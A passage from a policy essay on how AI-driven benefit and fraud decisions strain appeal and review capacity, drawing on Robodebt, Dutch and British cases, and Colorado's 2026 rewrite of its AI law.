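Suppose an agency doubles its fraud checks from 10,000 to 20,000 a month. If people dispute 5% of them and each dispute takes three hours to review, the monthly review work rises from 1,500 hours to 3,000. If the agency increases its reviewers' time by 20%, to 1,800 hours, the elasticity is 0.2 and the backlog grows by 400 disputes a month. The backlog would not grow if better decisions reduced the disputed share to 3%, or if each dispute took 1.8 hours. A low elasticity therefore suggests there may be a problem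 but doesn't prove it.

The available figures support part of the argument. The average wait for a British social security appeal has nearly doubled since 2013. AI is not the main cause, because human case managers made most of the decisions being appealed, but the tribunals have little room for more appeals. The Dutch compensation office missed most of the deadlines judges set, which shows how long it can take to correct individual cases after a mass error. Regulators are also short of capacity. The July amendments to the AI Act attribute some of the delay to late national authorities and call on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent, expert staff.

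The argument is weaker for ordinary applications, because AI does not increase the number of disabled people who need a benefit. An agency that automates these decisions may just make the same number sooner. The danger is greater where the institution chooses how many cases to pursue, as it does with fraud checks, debt notices and reviews of old claims. Robodebt could reach hundreds of thousands of people because staff no longer had to investigate each mismatch.

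Some kinds of oversight also don't need to grow with the number of decisions. A random audit of 3,000 decisions gives almost the same information about the error rate whether the system made 100,000 decisions or ten million. Reviewing whole systems takes few staff. If an independent review took 40 hours, the Department of Veterans Affairs could review all 90 of its high-impact uses in a year with about two full-time staff. Hearing individual people takes the most staff time, so an institution should consider that first when it plans to expand.

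### Can AI help the reviewers and the claimants?

AI could shorten disputes by assembling the file, checking sums and finding earlier cases with the same fault. Claude has already searched far more of Anthropic's test transcripts than staff could have read. Finding similar cases is especially valuable because one successful appeal could then correct thousands of decisions, which did not happen when Robodebt recipients won their appeals. But reviewers may adopt the AI's conclusion, so an appeal body should use AI to find evidence and let a person judge it.

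Claimants' use of AI may lengthen the queue. Many people who are refused a disability benefit give up without appealing. If a chatbot made appealing easier and appeals doubled, the tribunal would need twice the capacity to spend the same time on each case. That would still be an improvement if many of the new appeals were justified. But people representing themselves have cited cases invented by AI, which judges and opponents had to check, so poor AI help can add work without helping anyone.

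The Stanford essay suggests judging such tools by who gains the power to act, contest a decision, get an explanation and compel a correction. A chatbot that helps a claimant find the missing medical letter passes that test, but one that answers her questions and cannot transfer her to an official who can change the decision fails it, even if it reduces phone calls.

### Are the duties too heavy or too weak?

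The argument against heavy legal duties is that they can delay tools that protect people. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could see a risk score. If paperwork had delayed that tool by a year, some children would have been hurt as a result. Compliance costs might also drive small suppliers out of the market, because they can't spread those costs over as many customers as large suppliers can.

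These concerns persuaded Colorado's legislators to replace the state's AI law. The new law drops mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) identifies as two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider worries about overregulation, including the federal government's efforts to override state AI laws. Because the old law never took effect, nobody measured what it would have cost or prevented.

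Colorado kept the duties that companies owe directly to the affected person. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists these as disclosure, an explanation after a bad outcome, correction of data and meaningful human review. These rights are valuable, but they depend on people using them. Someone who assumes a refusal is correct won't ask for a review, and without a required assessment the company may never look for cases like hers. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that companies must keep records for only three years, which may be too short if a pattern of errors takes longer to emerge.

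Critics of heavy rules are most persuasive when they object to documents that nobody uses. Amsterdam had completed its bias tests and consultations before its welfare model failed in a live pilot, so a longer questionnaire would hardly have helped. Legislators could cut the forms and require a shadow trial and regular random audits, with published results. They should also protect people during pilots, because someone wrongly accused of fraud in a pilot needs an appeal as much as anyone accused later. The American exemption lets an agency try a tool quickly but asks it to let people opt out only "when possible".
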